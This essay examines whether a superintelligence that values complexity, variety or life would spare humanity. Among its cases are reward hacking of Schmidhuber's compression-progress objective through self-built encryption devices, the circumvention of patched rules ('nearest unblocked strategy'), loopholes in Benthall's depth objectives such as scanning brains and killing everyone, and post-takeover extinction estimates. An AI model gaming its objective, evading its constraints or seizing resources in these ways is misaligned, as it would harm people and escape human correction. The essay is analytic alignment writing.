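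An AI that valued life might decide against keeping people for a different reason. It would compare the Earth with and without them, and people have not been good for most other living things. They have cleared forests for farms and crowded out most of the large wild animals. After people left the area around the Chernobyl nuclear plant, wolves, elk and wild boar did well there despite the radiation. Some environmentalists think the planet would be better off without humans, though most of them reject killing anybody and want people to stop having children instead.

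Humans may make life as a whole safer now, because they are the only species that might stop an asteroid or carry living things to another planet. A superintelligence could do both itself, so it would not need humans for this.

A more promising argument is that the damage comes mainly from how people live, especially how they get their food. An AI that could restore a biosphere could presumably also make food in tanks, let farmland return to forest and leave people in their cities. It would have less reason to do this if it gave every organism equal weight, because people are a tiny minority of organisms and cities take up space. If it did spare people, it might require them to get permission to cut down a tree or have a third child.

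### Valuing the thing itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI values people as a source of something it could get elsewhere. But people sometimes value a particular thing and won't accept a substitute, even a better one. A man who owns a portrait of his grandmother will probably not exchange it for a better portrait of somebody else's, and a museum would refuse to trade an original Rembrandt for a perfect copy, even if it were offered money as well. An AI that valued humanity in this way could find designs more interesting than humans and still not want to replace anyone.

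Let c(x) be how complex or interesting x is. An AI that values the property wants the sum

Σ c(x)

to be as large as possible, where x ranges over everything that exists. An AI that values particular things might use the same sum but include only things that existed when it first came to value them. Suppose that humanity scores 100, and that a world of lizard-people made from the same matter would score 130. The AI that values the property gains 30 by making the exchange. The AI that values particular things loses 100, because the lizard-people don't count.

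Most people are somewhere in between. Someone may love the house she grew up in and still leave it for a much better one. An AI that gave humanity a bonus of 50 for already existing would turn down the lizard-people at 130 but accept a replacement that scored 160. As it got better at designing replacements, it would eventually find one that scored high enough.

This defence therefore protects people permanently only if the AI is also so attached to them that no rival could outweigh the attachment. A love of complexity doesn't provide that attachment, since the rival would satisfy it just as well. The attachment also has to be to people in particular, because a general respect for whatever already exists would equally protect tapeworms and the rocks on Mars.

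The AI would need to be attached to actual people and also want them to go on changing as they chose. If it preserved a city the way museums preserve paintings, by preventing change, the city would have no births, no new buildings and no new songs. Developers who knew how to give an AI this kind of attachment could do so directly, without making it value complexity.

### Real history

On this defence, human history is valuable because it is real, and nobody can manufacture a real past. A cast of a fossil can match the original down to the smallest ridge, but no animal left it in the mud. Similarly, an AI could build a civilization as intricate as the human one, with libraries full of books about wars that never happened.

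Measures of complexity don't distinguish an original from an exact copy. An exact cast of a fossil has the same logical depth and Kolmogorov complexity as the fossil. To prefer the original, the AI would have to care about where things came from as well as what they are like. Some people have this preference, and collectors pay far more for an original than for a copy they can't tell apart from it. But it is an extra value, and somebody would have to explain why the AI would have it.

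Even an AI that treasured real history might not want any more of it, in which case valuing history would not lead it to protect living people. The ruins of Pompeii are among the most valued in the world, but the eruption that preserved them killed many of the people who lived there. An AI could similarly end humanity and keep the ruins, which would be just as authentic afterwards.

The AI must also prefer human history to other histories that could begin. If it made lizard-people, their own real history would begin that day. Because humans made the AI, it could even regard its own future as a continuation of human history.

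### Room for humans beside something better

A defence based on variety doesn't require humans to be the best at anything. A zoo with ten tigers may well prefer an ordinary frog to an eleventh tiger. Musk appealed to variety when he told Patel on Cheeky Pint that scope matters as well as scale. Patel then described a future in which a million kinds of robot have their own star systems and humans stay on Earth. The AI in that future can keep humans along with everything more interesting.

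How much humans add to such a collection depends on what else is in it. Suppose the human world contains 1,000 patterns, and the AI values each thing for the patterns that nothing else in its collection has. If the rest of the collection is rocks, humans add close to 1,000. If the AI makes lizard-people who share 600 of these patterns, humans add only 400. If it then makes a third civilization with 350 of the remaining 400, humans add 50. An AI that kept filling the galaxy with new kinds of minds would therefore have less and less reason to keep the old ones.

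The number might never reach zero, because human languages, faces and customs contain so many accidental details that no other civilization is likely to repeat them all. The defence therefore also depends on the AI caring enough about this remainder to give up whatever else it could do with the Earth. That is possible if it has plenty of room elsewhere.

Valuing variety would also give the AI little reason to keep many people or treat them well. A stamp collector may want only one of each stamp. The AI might keep a few thousand people and stop them from imitating the robots, so that they stayed different. It might even raise some of them in the dark and others without language to increase the variety among them. The defence rules this out only if the AI also cares how people's lives go.

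### Whether replacement would be a loss

Some people think the world would be no worse if richer minds replaced humanity. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, according to a report that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed everybody, since humans also succeeded their predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, and answer him without favouring humans. They would like people to build strange new minds one day, but they think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious and would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing conscious beings. Soares imagines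 one that burns every human and alien child for fuel and then fills whole galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex in the technical sense, and no two puppets utter the same lines, but nobody is there to watch. Alexander is more willing to accept successors, provided that they are conscious, are separate individuals and care about things like art and philosophy. But he thinks people would be right to stop an alien fleet with all these qualities from killing everyone and taking the Earth's resources, because people have a right to their lives.

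## What an AI maximizing a formal measure of interest would build

Guesses about how an interested AI would treat people are hard to check when nobody has specified exactly what it wants. Schmidhuber has a formula for interestingness, and Sebastian Benthall has proposed objectives that measure logical depth relative to human history. Both are precise enough to work out roughly what an AI maximizing them would build, and the AI would not need living people in either case.

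### Schmidhuber's reward

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has ever done and sensed, and keeps looking for shorter ways to record it. When it finds one, it gets a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

r = C(p_old, x) − C(p_new, x)

Here x is the agent's whole history so far, p_old is the compression program it was using, p_new is the improved program, and C(p, x) is the number of bits needed to record x with program p, counting the bits of the program itself. Both programs must compress the same history, because otherwise new observations would lengthen the record and hide the improvement.

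Suppose the agent has 10,000 bits of measurements of falling balls and at first can only store them in full. Then it discovers a law of motion that takes 500 bits to write down. The law doesn't predict the small measurement errors, which take another 3,000 bits. The record has shrunk to 3,500 bits, so the agent's reward is 6,500, the number of bits saved. The agent gets no reward for the next ball, because it already knows the law.

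An agent in a dark room soon stops earning rewards because it can already predict everything it sees. It earns none from watching a screen of white noise, because it never finds a shorter description of the noise. It earns the most from things it can't yet compress but can learn to.

Schmidhuber thinks this one principle explains science, art and humour. Newton's short law of gravity compresses a vast number of observations of apples and other falling objects, and Einstein's theory then compressed the deviations from Newton's law. A listener choosing a song should avoid one she has just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. Jokes, like many works of art, combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts separately. Schmidhuber recalls learning to juggle as an adult and seeing an "idiotic grin" on his face in the mirror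 whenever he improved. He admits such evidence is anecdotal, and suggests experiments to test whether people enjoy a pattern most while their predictions of it are improving fastest.

He presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), writing during the talk, objected that much creative work doesn't reduce things to their essence. The blogger's example was Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*: even if simple fractal equations lie behind it, people admire the painting and not the equations. The objection is fair, because someone who has had the same picture in her kitchen for thirty years has presumably stopped learning to compress it but may still love it.

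### Agents in front of a television

Schmidhuber's first version of artificial curiosity, from 1990, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that it would learn from them. In 1991 he pointed out that such an agent would get stuck on anything it could never learn to predict.

Each toss of a fair coin takes one bit to record, however much an agent has learned. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore earns one bit at every toss, while an agent rewarded for compression progress earns nothing, because no program can reliably record fair tosses in less space.

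Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching static. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error then took much longer to learn to get through the maze.

Researchers have since tried several other rewards, and *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the main ones. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Learning progress measures how much the agent improves at a task. A third method trains several models at once and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. Static should stop earning reward under all three, because the agent's beliefs and skills stop changing and the models settle on the same poor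 forecast.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new way to monitor learning progress, partly inspired by evidence that people track their own learning while they explore. It describes reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, more than thirty years after Schmidhuber identified it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that most of these rewards measure what an agent has learned only after it has learned it, but an agent with limited time needs to know in advance what is worth studying. They consider the shortest program that can produce some data within a given number of steps. As the agent allows more steps, the length of this program drops suddenly at certain points, and they count each drop as a discovery.

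They ask whether past drops predict future ones. Let m be the complexity of the model that gave the last drop, and t the complexity the agent has searched up to since then. Under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of any further drop is roughly

2^(−(t − m))

leaving out some smaller terms. Searching ten bits further without success makes another discovery about a thousand times less likely. Under a third assumption, which penalizes data that take a long time to compute, the chance is close to zero from the start.

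The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs on the largest. There too, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average.

An AI that followed this rule would stay interested in people only if it had recently learned something from them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that some things are exceptions, including living organisms and the weather, because each discovery about them seems to uncover new puzzles. People might therefore stay interesting too. But their other examples are the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, which an AI could explore on a computer for as long as it liked.

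### The encrypted zeros

Static doesn't fool an agent that seeks compression progress, but the agent could build a device that would, by encrypting a very simple message and later revealing the key. Yudkowsky put this idea to Schmidhuber in the questions after the 2009 talk, and describes it in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *AI Alignment*, the text of a talk he gave in 2016.

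Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million zeros, and shows the AI the result. Well-encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so the AI needs about a million bits to record it. Then the device shows the AI the key. The AI can now replace the million bits with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros using that key, which might take 50 bits on top of the key.

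The digits and the key together take 1,000,256 bits with the old program and 306 with the new one. The reward is therefore 999,950 bits, more than 150 times what the AI got for discovering how balls fall. The first time, the AI must also store the encryption method, which might take several thousand bits. The device then picks another key and repeats the process, which it can do forever.

Hardly anything could beat this. New observations make the record longer, and each reward is the amount by which learning makes it shorter. Adding up all the rewards in the AI's life therefore gives

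total reward = A − L

where A is the number of bits each observation took to record when it arrived, summed over all observations, and L is the length of the final record. To make A as large as possible, everything should look like noise when it arrives. To make L as small as possible, it should all prove to be trivial. The encrypted zeros come very close to doing both.

Science yields much less reward. Much of what a scientist sees, such as the walls of the laboratory, is predictable when it arrives, which keeps A low, and measurement errors never become compressible, which keeps L high. Schmidhuber estimates that human senses supply roughly 100,000 bits a second for up to three billion seconds, which limits a lifetime's reward to about 3 × 10^14 bits. Someone who only watched the device would get within 0.05% of that limit.

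The trick works only on an AI with limited computing power. After a few rounds, the AI would realize that it was looking at encrypted zeros, but it would still have 2^256 possible keys to try. An AI with unlimited computing power could find the key without help, but it would also see every other pattern in its data immediately, so it would never make progress or earn a reward.

An AI with this objective would probably build as many of these devices as it could watch, then add sensors and memory to watch more. People would give it little reward by comparison, and it could use the matter they are made of.

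It isn't clear that Schmidhuber ever wanted this to be a powerful AI's only goal. Yudkowsky remembers him offering it as the only goal anyone needs to program into an AI. The New Atlantis's live blog of the talk describes a theory of curiosity, art and humour and mentions no such proposal, though the blogger could easily have missed a remark. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber combines the curiosity reward with rewards for outside tasks, and allows that curiosity may sometimes "kill the cat". He also reports experiments in which curiosity helped agents earn those outside rewards faster. Yudkowsky's device seems to be a decisive objection to making compression progress a powerful AI's only goal.

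### Trying to repair the measure

Schmidhuber's paper already suggests one repair, which is that the score could count a program's running time as well as its length. Each program's score becomes its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Copying out a million digits takes about a million steps, which adds about 20 bits to the score. Regenerating them with the key might take a hundred million steps, which would add about 27. The penalty therefore reduces a reward of nearly a million bits by about 7 bits.

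A more natural response is to forbid the AI to earn rewards from puzzles it made itself. But Schmidhuber wants a curious agent to make some of its own data, as physicists do when they design experiments and composers do when they write music. A narrower rule could forbid rewards only for patterns the AI had deliberately hidden from itself. The AI could get around this rule by building a second AI and leaving it to think of the device.

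MIRI calls this kind of evasion the "nearest unblocked strategy". In its example, an AI built to make people smile proposes giving them heroin. When the programmers forbid drugs, the AI looks for a way to make people's brains produce opiates.

Suppose the rule allowed only humans to set the puzzles. Humans would then be valuable to the AI only for choosing keys. It would have no reason to let them do anything else, and some reason to breed people who could choose keys faster.

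A better repair would reward a discovery only if it also helped the AI to compress something else. This captures part of what is good about the law of gravity, which applies to moons as well as apples. The key to one batch of zeros is useless for anything else. But the AI could build its devices in pairs that shared each key, so that what it learned from one would help it with the other.

The rewards designed for noisy televisions don't solve the problem, because an AI that learns the key really has learned something. Rewarding disagreement between models works better at first. Before the device reveals the key, every model gives each digit a probability of one half, so they don't disagree. But the AI could build a machine that follows a simple rule for a minute and then switches to another at random. Its models would disagree about each new rule until they had learned it, and by then the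 next would be due. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's forecasting rule would make matters worse, because it favours whatever has led to progress most recently, and at 100,000 bits a second the encryption device leads to progress every ten seconds.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also discuss a system called OMNI, which asks a language model what a person would find worth learning next. The language model would surely reject the millionth batch of zeros, but the system would then be relying on human judgement, as the model has absorbed it, instead of the formula. They doubt that this would generalize well, since a lesson that teaches a person a lot may teach a machine very little. An AI searching hard for things the language model accepts might also find some that no person would accept.

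None of these repairs makes the formula work as a complete goal. Someone may think of a better repair, but a superintelligence would have much longer to look for a way around it.

### Benthall's two objectives

After hearing Bostrom speak at Berkeley, Benthall became interested in what goal to give an all-powerful optimizing machine so that it wouldn't end human history. He wasn't trying to specify a utopia, and said that people might still stub their toes now and then.

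He also didn't want to have to decide what is essential about humanity. His idea was to give the machine a description of everything about people that might possibly matter, and reward it for futures that build on that description. His formulas use these symbols:

- u is a description of the universe at some future time.
- h is a description of humanity when the machine starts work, including bodies, brains, DNA, culture and technology, and perhaps the whole record of history.
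- D(u) is the logical depth of u, roughly the time a near-shortest program needs to produce it.
- D(u/h) is the depth of u relative to h, meaning the time needed if the program gets h for free.

He first proposed that the machine maximize D(u/h)/D(u). After some discussion he replaced this with D(u) − D(u/h), the computing time that knowing about humanity saves.

The table compares the two objectives in four possible futures. It assumes that human history took 100 units of time to compute, and treats depths as additive, which is only roughly true.

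| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | D(u/h)/D(u) | D(u) − D(u/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on living and developing | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Machines replace people and compute something unrelated | 150 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| The machine keeps a file of h and nothing else that is deep | 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100 |
| The machine freezes people and computes something unrelated | 250 | 150 | 0.6 | 100 |

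The first objective rewards the opposite of what Benthall wanted. If a future builds on humanity, knowing h saves a lot of time, so D(u/h) is much smaller than D(u) and the score is low. If a future doesn't build on humanity at all, knowing h doesn't help, and the score is about 1.

One commenter asked why the machine wouldn't overwrite human brains with a program for solving satisfiability problems. Benthall replied that this would increase D(u), the denominator of the fraction. But it would also increase the numerator, D(u/h), by about as much, so the counterexample works.

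The same commenter also described a spy, Alice, who hides a deep message by combining it with random-looking digits that her enemy Bob doesn't have. To Bob the result is noise, which is shallow. Bennett's combination of a deep string with a random one works the same way, and this method is an even bigger problem for the first objective. Suppose h contains a billion bits of accidents, such as who inherited which version of which gene. The machine computes a billion-digit string that has a short program but takes 10^30 steps to produce, and combines it with those accidents. Without h, the shortest program for the result prints it in about 10^9 steps. With h, the shortest program has to compute the deep string first, which takes 10^30 steps. The score is about 10^21, although Benthall had thought it could never exceed 1.

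He answered that h, unlike Alice's random digits, is deep. That is true, but h also contains a huge number of accidents, and the trick requires only those.

Both counterexamples fail against the second objective. The satisfiability program scores about zero, because h doesn't help compute its results, and Alice's trick scores far below zero.

The commenters tried other ways to break the second objective. One imagined a machine that puts people in stasis pods and superheats the moon to raise D(u). As Benthall pointed out, this confuses depth with entropy, since heating the moon would make it more random but hardly any deeper.

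The stasis pods are a more serious problem. Benthall conceded that the machine might do better by freezing humanity and filling space with intricate fractal machinery. He estimated that D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h), which makes the score D(h), or 100 in the table. Freezing people therefore wouldn't lower the score, although the machinery wouldn't raise it.

The same is true of the file. In the discussion Benthall gave a rough inequality which implies that knowing h cannot save more time than h took to produce:

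D(u) − D(u/h) ≤ D(h)

A file containing h already reaches this limit, and no living civilization can do noticeably better. One commenter suggested that the machine might scan everybody's brain, store the scans on a hard drive in a secure building and kill everyone. This counterexample works because the objective gives the machine no reason to prefer living people to the hard drive, which is much easier to maintain.

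Benthall said that keeping humanity in something like cryogenic storage until a danger had passed would count as maintaining human existence. He might therefore accept the pods if someone eventually opened them, but his objective gives the machine no reason to do so.

Another commenter predicted that the machine would scramble h in a long series of steps and cover the universe with copies of the result. This fails if the result is short, because the shortest program can print it over and over without using h. If the result is so long that its shortest description has to start from h, the score is about D(h) again. The commenter was right that the machine needn't use anything interesting about human life, but it would have no reason to scramble h when it could keep the original file.

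One commenter suggested that the machine might use people as parts of an enormous computer. Benthall replied that little of the depth in the computer's results would come from humanity. That is true, but the people inside it would still carry most of the information in h, so this future would score about as well as one in which they were free. Another commenter worried that people might produce more depth in pain, because it makes them think frantically. This is less convincing, since a machine that needed more computation could get it much faster from computers.

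One objection is that if programmers could describe humanity in enough detail to write h, they could simply tell the machine not to let h cease to exist. Benthall answered that h can include everything, so nobody has to know which parts matter. But the simpler instruction could use the same h, so the formula seems more complicated without protecting humanity any better. One commenter also pointed out that the formula gives the machine no reason to prefer a future in which somebody doesn't stub their toe. Developers therefore couldn't test it on a weak AI and see whether it made anyone's life better.

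Depth is also impossible to compute in general. Benthall hoped that this would slow the machine down. More likely, the machine would use an estimate of depth, and might then fill the universe with things whose depth it overestimated.

### Why the highest score looks so strange

Both proposals rank familiar things sensibly. Science does produce more compression progress than staring at a wall, and human history is deep. But a measure can do this and still give its highest score to something nobody had thought of. MIRI calls one version of this problem "edge instantiation", in which a powerful search tends to end at an extreme. An AI maximizing the number of smiles would make them as small as possible, and might cover whole galaxies with smiley faces the size of molecules.

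*Complexity of value*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, suggests why people's values don't lead them to an obsession with decoding zeros. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes "adventure and novelty", but also love, friendship, freedom, health, peace, beauty and a just distribution of goods. A person who became obsessed with decoding zeros would start to miss these other things, whereas an AI that wanted only compression progress would not.

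Arbital also argues that no short formula is likely to capture everything on such a list, since most long strings have no short description. This argument is weak by itself, because human values are not a randomly chosen string. The positions of the planets also looked complicated until people found short laws that predicted them. The better evidence is that people have proposed many simple goals for AI, and critics have usually found terrible ways to satisfy them. One commenter on the page allows an exception for anyone who thinks maximizing complexity is what matters, but even someone with that view would probably be disappointed by a universe full of encrypted zeros.

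The same problem can affect an AI whose goal also includes other things. Suppose its score is people's wellbeing plus a thousandth of the bits it saves. If it saves 100,000 bits a second by watching one encryption device, it gains 100 points a second. With a million devices and enough sensors to watch them all, it would gain 100 million points a second. If nothing limits this part of the score, the AI will keep building devices as long as each one adds more points than it subtracts by reducing people's wellbeing.

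The AI would be much less dangerous if each additional bit saved counted for less than the one before. If the score rose with the logarithm of the bits saved, going from one billion to two billion would raise it no more than going from ten to twenty, so the AI would soon have little to gain from more devices. But it would still use the devices to get compression progress. People would be safe because the AI cared about their wellbeing, and the weight on complexity would not make them any safer.

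An AI that had learned to like complexity from human writing, rather than from a formula, could find the millionth batch of zeros as boring as a person would. If it wasn't searching for the highest possible score, it might never think of the device. Developers who hoped for this would be trusting the AI to have learned a human sense of what is interesting, and to keep it as it got better at searching for alternatives.

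## Whether a weak concern would survive competition for resources and error

An AI with many goals might care about complex life only a little. Optimists think that would be enough, because a superintelligence could spare humanity while giving up almost nothing else it wanted. They could be wrong even if the AI's concern is real, because sparing humanity might mean giving up more than they expect, or the AI might make a mistake.

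### The Earth's share of the sun

By the time sunlight has travelled as far as the Earth, it covers a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the sun. The Earth, whose radius is R, catches a disc of that light with area πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about four and a half parts in ten billion. Musk gave much the same figure on Cheeky Pint, half a billionth, while explaining why he wants to put computers in space. An AI that took all the rest would have 99.99999995 percent of the sun's output.

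Yudkowsky accepts the figure but doesn't find it reassuring. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and that Arnault will not send it to you just because he can afford to. Stockfish, a chess program, competes for every pawn even when it is certain to win. Somebody could write a version that let its opponent keep a pawn or two, but that would take extra work.

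People also could not count on buying their sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but Yudkowsky notes that the law assumes both sides go on existing. A superintelligence would gain by leaving people their sunlight only if they could use it to make more of what the superintelligence wanted than the superintelligence could make with it.

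His argument is aimed at people who expect an indifferent AI to leave the Earth alone because space is big. It doesn't answer those who think the AI would care slightly, since Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted it.

### How slight a concern could be

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimates that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He was replying to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy life on Earth. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Christiano says most societies would spend far more than that to spare strangers they hardly care about, treat fictional characters well or respect gods they don't believe in.

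Whether a small concern is enough depends on its form. Suppose an AI has a billion units of resources and scores one point for every unit it uses to make titanium cubes. Sparing the Earth would use 0.45 units. If the AI also scores one point if life on Earth survives, it will spare the Earth, because it gains 1 point and loses 0.45. The point for life is about a billionth of its total score.

Now suppose the AI scores a tenth of a point for every unit it spends on complex life, anywhere and of any kind. This concern would save nobody, even though it looks much stronger. Spending 0.45 units on the Earth would bring 0.045 points, and spending them on cubes would bring 0.45, so the AI would spend everything on cubes.

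A weak concern therefore protects people only if a small amount of life satisfies it. A wish for the Earth to survive meets that condition better than a wish for as much complexity as possible.

### The nearest source of material

The Earth is a tiny part of what a superintelligence might eventually control, but at first it would be nearly all the AI had. The AI's factories, mines and power stations would all be here, and it would need them to reach anything else.

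Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry are a more plausible danger to the climate than anything built around the sun. Even clean power stations give off heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. An industry that used a hundred times as much power as people do, all of it nuclear, would warm the planet by about 1°C through waste heat alone, and one that used a thousand times as much would warm it by about 10°C. If the industry doubled every year, its power use would grow tenfold, from the first level to the second, in little more than three years.

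An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have to slow down or move its factories into space sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A delay matters to a patient AI because distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands. But Greenblatt thinks the loss would probably be well under a billionth of the resources the AI could ever get.

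Soares also mentions the temptation to burn the forests and everything that lives in them for energy. He recalls that a square metre of living things holds about ten times the energy it receives as sunlight in a day, though he hadn't checked the figure in years. Burning them might speed up an AI's first projects, but Christiano calls the gain a rounding error even compared with the month's delay.

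This assumes that the AI is patient. If it values everything 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of its future by about 0.8 percent. That is nearly eight million times a billionth, so its concern for life would have to be that much stronger to outweigh the delay. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is less likely to seize power, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won, and that it would be more willing to make a deal with people.

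### Collectors around the sun

Soares expects the Earth to freeze once an AI has surrounded the sun with energy collectors. Waste heat from the collectors might prevent that, since some of it would reach the Earth as infrared. But plants can't grow on infrared light alone, so people would lose their crops either way.

The AI could leave a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth. The gap would have to be large, because the sun is a wide disc in the sky and light from all of it has to get through. If the collectors were as far from the sun as Mercury is, the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 km. That is about 14 millionths of the sphere, some 30,000 times the Earth's share of the light. Most of the light that came through would miss the Earth, and other collectors further out could catch it.

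The gap would also have to follow the Earth around the sun once a year, while collectors at Mercury's distance orbited every 88 days. Each collector could turn edge-on whenever it crossed the line between the sun and the Earth. A civilization that could enclose a star would not find this difficult, but it would have to plan for the gap and keep maintaining it. If it stopped maintaining the collectors properly, dead ones would drift into the gap.

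An AI might want the sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the physical limit on a computer's speed is proportional to the energy in its mass. If the AI took the sun apart, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would no longer help.

Even then, it could light the Earth artificially. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which the AI could produce by fusing 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second. With perfectly efficient lamps, a billion years of daylight would use up about four trillionths of the sun's mass. That is again a trivial amount, but the AI would now have to build people a replacement for the sun, whereas earlier it only had to leave a gap.

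### Cheaper ways to satisfy a small concern

An AI that cared slightly about human survival would look for the way to secure it that used the fewest resources. Greenblatt points out that it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take under a billionth of the AI's resources, and running people as software more like a trillionth. An AI willing to give up a hundred-billionth would therefore run people as software and not preserve the Earth.

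Even living bodies need little energy, by Yudkowsky's own figures. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. If the AI could make food without waste, feeding them would take about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that now falls on the Earth. The rest falls on oceans, deserts and forests, and the life in them.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes expects something worse than a shelter. He thinks that if an AI with some slight concern for humans took over, that concern would nearly always lead it to run crude simulated people who praised its work all day. He thinks an AI would care about actual humans only if its makers had done a great many things right, in which case it would probably not have seized power.

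### Whether slight concern is easy to get

Soares says that making an AI care "a tiny bit" is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He means a concern that would last after the AI had become as capable as it could be and had reflected on its goals. He doesn't argue for this at length in the essay, but he refers readers to the orthogonality thesis and to the idea that human values are fragile, meaning that a small error in specifying them can lose most of what matters.

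The claim makes sense if the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing. In that case, developers who could get a superintelligence to devote one part in a billion of its effort to helping people live as they would wish could presumably get it to devote more.

Christiano answers that nobody may need to do this on purpose. People will have made the AI and interacted with it, and he thinks minds form their preferences messily, so there are many ways it could end up caring about them slightly. He says he could understand someone putting the chance of this as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

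Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects the AI to build an improved version of that thing, which he doesn't count as sparing anybody. He compares the AI to people who set out to preserve nature and then rearrange it to stop wild animals from suffering.

Christiano's case is strongest for a concern about humanity in particular, which an accident of training could produce, and weaker for a taste for complexity, because that doesn't single people out.

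There is a similar disagreement about how far an AI would go to get what it wants. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that needing some power doesn't mean wanting more of it regardless of the harm to others. A father needs money and influence to look after his children, but getting more is not always in his interest. Svarc adds that capable AIs may have many goals, possibly including deference to people or a dislike of violence.

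Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from an AI having many goals. If it has a hundred, he thinks at least one will probably be a goal that more energy can always advance, and one is enough to make the AI want the sun's whole output. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle what happens to the Earth. The AI might also have a goal that the Earth's survival would satisfy, and its desire for more energy would have to outweigh that goal for it to take the last half-billionth of the sun's output, the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

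An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them for the chance of a reward. Christiano suggests that people in a future that went well might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI unsure whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Soares says that a related argument, about cooperating with distant civilizations the AI could never contact, has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

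Greenblatt estimates these risks on the assumption that misaligned AIs have taken over. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of impatience, a race between AIs or error. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 percent. After allowing for the possibility of a stronger motive, he estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. When he also includes deaths in the takeover itself and AIs that want people dead, he estimates that the chance of extinction is about 25 percent and the expected share of people killed is about half.

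In 2026 John Clark Levin replied that an AI is unlikely to kill billions of people and leave the rest alive. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. The AI would also have to care just enough to avoid killing everyone, but too little to mind killing most people. Levin compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a small minority kill something like 35 or 50 percent. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

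Both sets of figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. Levin's argument is persuasive for an AI that people can still resist, but less so for one so powerful that resistance would barely hinder it, since it could also stop people from fighting without killing them.

### Selection among many AIs

Schmidhuber doubts that anybody can choose the values that win. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he imagines somebody publishing the code for a self-improving AI that lets users insert any goal. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would then determine which goals help AIs to multiply and dominate the others. An AI that values life would prevail only if valuing life helped it to compete, or at least did it little harm.

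How much harm it does depends on what the AI spends. Say two AIs start out equal and one uses a share s of its output to preserve things, while the other puts everything into growth. By the time the second has doubled in size n times, the first is smaller by a factor of

2^(−sn)

Growing from the power humanity uses now to the full output of the sun takes about 44 doublings. After that growth, an AI that devoted 10 percent of its resources to preservation would be about 5 percent of the size of a rival that devoted nothing. At 1 percent, it would be 74 percent of the rival's size, and at a billionth, it would be behind by about three parts in a hundred million. A steady diversion of a billionth is far too small for selection to remove.

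A delay at the start is much more serious. If industry doubles every year, an AI that loses a month to save the Earth will be about 6 percent smaller than its rival. If industry doubles every month, the rival will be twice as large, and if it doubles every week, about 20 times as large. The rival might then take Mercury, the asteroids and the sun before the AI that delayed could claim any of them.

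For this reason, Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it could win one of them a much larger share of resources. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

An AI that cared about life could try to use everything for growth until it had won the competition, then devote as much as it liked to preserving life. That would work for planting forests on other planets, but it wouldn't save the people who were alive at the beginning unless the AI recorded them and brought them back afterwards.

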